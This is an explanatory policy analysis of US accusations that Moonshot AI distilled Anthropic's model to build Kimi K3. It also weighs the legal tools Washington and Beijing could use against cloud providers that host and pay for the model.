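On 22 July, less than a week after K3's launch, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. According to VOA Chinese (2026), Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export rules restrict, and had gained access to such chips in Thailand.

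Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to do so. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide after the Commerce Department told it on 12 June that it needed a licence to give foreigners access. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, about two weeks before K3's launch. That left Moonshot little time to collect outputs, but a developer can add such data late in training, so the dates don't rule out that Moonshot used them.

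Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation, according to The Jerusalem Post. Moonshot could have changed the architecture and also trained on a rival's outputs. The reported denial does not address the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*), though he has an interest in looser export rules.

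Distillation alone would be a weak reason to punish Moonshot. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI laboratory uses distillation, including on its own models. Fedasiuk argues that the US should instead punish large-scale fraud, such as disguising who is collecting a model's outputs.

The government repeated the distillation charge on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. An advisory imposes no restrictions, and K3 appeared on Bedrock 13 days later.

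On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had investigated for seven months and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The report says that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. It also says that the new licences requiring large users to negotiate are part of a Chinese strategy to make foreign companies dependent on cheap models and then charge for them.

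Moonshot's own finances explain the K3 licence at least as well as Beijing's wishes do. The company was short of chips, losing money and preparing to sell shares, so it had its own reasons to charge big hosts.

### Has Washington acted against Moonshot?

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were both possible for companies that stole American technology through distillation. That week, a spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the list, confirmed a formal investigation into Chinese AI companies' access to advanced American chips. An administration official told The Information that discussions about listing Moonshot were preliminary.

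Trade politics may explain some of the delay. In June, Reuters reported that the US had added no names to the Entity List since October 2025, although a government committee had approved additions. DeepSeek was among the Chinese companies whose listings were pending while Washington weighed the risks to trade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

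On 25 November, Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, but not Moonshot. Six have ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, and the seventh is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In the rule, Commerce cited a significant risk that the companies would divert chips but did not say that they had, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. So Commerce could probably list Moonshot without first proving what Kratsios said.

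In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would identify and punish foreign companies that extract the "key technical features" of closed American models, with sanctions as one possible punishment, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Another bill would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

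### What each legal tool would do

The table shows what a large American cloud could still do if the government used each tool against Moonshot.

| Tool | Run downloaded weights | Pay Moonshot | Get updates and support | Sell to federal customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Yes | Generally yes | Updates yes, joint engineering only in part | Yes |
| Blocking sanctions | Unclear | No | Support no, public downloads unclear | Yes, if it obeys the sanctions |
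| Supply-chain order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Yes, if it obeys the order |
| Narrow procurement ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without Kimi |
| Broad procurement ban | Only if it gives up federal contracts | Possibly | Possibly | Only if it stops using Kimi |

#### The Entity List

Sending specified American goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain that this requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country. For the seven companies added in November, it applies to everything under US export rules, and officials will normally refuse a licence.

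These rules restrict what a listed company receives, but K3's weights go from Moonshot to the cloud company. Export rules also generally don't cover material that anyone can download. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Amazon has hosted Zhipu's models on Bedrock, and Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026) reports that the American data company Snowflake added them in August.

Amazon could also keep paying Moonshot, because a royalty is not an export of goods or technology. It could accept new weights, even before their public release. But Amazon would probably need a licence if its engineers sent back unpublished code or details of how K3 runs on Amazon's own chips. It might avoid needing one for the code by publishing it. Monthly sales figures are unlikely to count as technology.

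Moonshot would be affected more than its hosts, because it would find American servers even harder to buy. It could still rent some computing power, since current rules largely don't restrict remote access. A bill known as RASA would change that by treating remote access to computers as an export, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If the bill became law and BIS used the new power, Amazon might have to stop renting overseas data centres to Moonshot while continuing to sell K3 on Bedrock.

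#### Blocking sanctions

The Treasury's sanctions office can put a company on its blocking list. Americans must then freeze any of the company's property they hold, and may not do business with it without the Treasury's permission. If Moonshot were listed, Amazon would have to put any money it already owed Moonshot into a frozen account. It couldn't pay one of Moonshot's foreign subsidiaries instead, because the sanctions would cover any company in which Moonshot owned at least half. Amazon would also lose early access to new models and help from Moonshot's engineers.

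It is less clear whether Amazon could keep running K3. Amazon has its own copy and needs nothing from Moonshot to use it. But sanctions rules treat copyrights and contracts as property, so selling K3 under Moonshot's licence might count as dealing in frozen property. If Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, the Treasury would have less to freeze.

A host might also rely on an exemption in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The act does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges cited this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Model weights fit the exemption less naturally than videos do, and a large cloud would probably withdraw K3 or ask the Treasury for permission before testing the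 argument in court.

A milder measure would not affect the hosting or the payments but could still hurt Moonshot. An article in Just Security proposes escalating in phases, using the Entity List, a new sanctions order and a separate Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies. Americans may not buy publicly traded shares in companies on the Treasury list, so adding Moonshot to it could reduce demand for the company's shares just as it was trying to raise $3 billion.

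#### Rules on foreign technology

A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals involving information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. The department must first find that the deals pose an undue or unacceptable risk. This power is better suited to stopping hosting than the Entity List is, because it covers technology that Americans buy, install and use.

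Commerce used this power in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It first banned new sales in the United States and later banned updates, but it did not punish customers who kept the software. A similar order against Moonshot could make Amazon and Microsoft stop selling Kimi while allowing a bank to keep running its own copy. A narrower order could allow hosting on conditions such as security testing or a ban on sharing customers' data with Moonshot.

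According to Lawfare, the administration was considering an executive order in the summer that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations sent the government a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Microsoft already offered K3 through Fireworks at the time, so it had money at stake.

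An order against hosts would not remove K3 from the internet. As Khawam notes, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and governments largely do too. Small companies could download a copy from abroad and run it quietly. But the three clouds are large, visible and easy to fine, and most customers can't run K3 without a host.

#### Federal procurement bans

The government can also refuse to buy Chinese models for its own use. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A similar order on Moonshot would cost Amazon and Microsoft little, because they could leave Kimi out of their services for government customers and keep selling it to everyone else.

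The two House chairs want to go further. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Under such a ban, a contractor could not use Kimi to write software for an agency, even if the finished product did not include the model. A power company might also have to remove Kimi from some systems.

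The effect of such a ban on cloud companies would depend heavily on its wording. Congress's 2018 restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, stop agencies from buying the equipment. They also stop agencies from signing contracts with companies that use it as an important part of their own systems, even if the contracts are for unrelated work. If Congress wrote a rule like that for Chinese AI models, Amazon might have to choose between K3 and its federal business, in which case it would drop K3.

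### Why paying adds to the risk

A host that downloads free weights owes the developer no money and expects no help, so new sanctions would only raise the question of whether it could keep using its copy. A revenue share requires the host to pay the developer regularly, and usually comes with audits, technical help and promises about future models. Sanctions could immediately make the payments or any of these other dealings illegal.

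Suppose a cloud provider sells $100 million of K3 a year and pays Moonshot its 30% in equal instalments of $7.5 million at the end of each quarter. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot the day before a payment and the provider sent it anyway, the civil penalty could reach $15 million, twice the payment. The Treasury would not have to show that the provider meant to break the law.

A careful cloud company would therefore ask for the right to suspend payments and end the agreement if the law changed. It might also want permission to keep serving K3 while customers moved to another model. Moonshot would have good reason to resist, since the host could then keep selling K3 without paying Moonshot.

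The contract also creates political risk before any law changes. Investigators could ask Amazon how much it had paid a company that US officials accuse of theft, and what information it had shared. Amazon can host K2.5 for free, so there may be no payments for investigators to ask about with that model.

### Should the government stop the deals?

Supporters of restrictions object to American companies financing a developer that may have taken American technology. VOA Chinese described concern that cloud providers would give Moonshot worldwide distribution, computing power and revenue while it was under scrutiny. If the accusations are true, Anthropic would in effect have helped build a competing model, and sales of that model would fund its successor.

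The two House chairs also fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models may be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Hosting the model in the United States keeps prompts away from Moonshot but does not resolve this concern, because the model could still contain faults or hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

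Opponents of a ban can point out that the American host keeps at least 70% of the revenue. Customers can use K3 without sending data to a Chinese company, and the government can inspect or regulate a service in the United States more easily than one in China. If American clouds dropped K3, some customers would switch to Moonshot's own service or to foreign hosts, which would be worse for data security and American revenue.

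Even $150 million a year from the three clouds would be small next to the billions Moonshot has raised from investors. Stopping the payments would make its listing harder to sell to investors, but Moonshot could keep training models for some time. Fedasiuk argues that stopping distillation would slow Chinese laboratories but not halt them, because they also do serious research of their own.

Two papers recommend testing instead of a ban. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for all models, wherever they come from. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) proposes that cloud providers and federal buyers adopt testing standards. Testing would address the security risk better than stopping the payments, since a free model can be just as dangerous as one that earns its developer a royalty. It would not help Anthropic if Moonshot did copy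 Fable.

The case for blocking the payments depends mostly on whether the accusations are true. The government could strengthen that case by publishing its evidence, or at least the results of the BIS investigation.

### Could China limit the deals?

Beijing could also stop Moonshot from supplying American clouds. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. The House report mentions possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Moonshot still supplied K3.1 Pro to Microsoft in November, so any new rule either had not taken effect or allowed such deals.

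China requires companies to get permission before they export certain technologies, and licensing a technology to a foreign company can count as exporting it. In 2020, Beijing added recommendation systems like TikTok's to its restricted list, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. It could add large language models too. That could prevent Moonshot from giving Microsoft or Amazon the next model early, or from publishing it at all, but it would not undo K3's release.

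Chinese policy also gives Beijing a reason to let the deals continue. According to the House report, the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Being hosted on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms serves that aim. In *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times quoted an expert who welcomed a possible deal as a chance for a Chinese model to enter the American market "as a rule-setter".

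If Washington imposed sanctions, cloud providers that obeyed them could face legal trouble in China. A 2021 Chinese law allows companies to sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions that Beijing considers discriminatory. Microsoft and Amazon both do business in China, so Moonshot could try to recover the blocked payments by suing them there.
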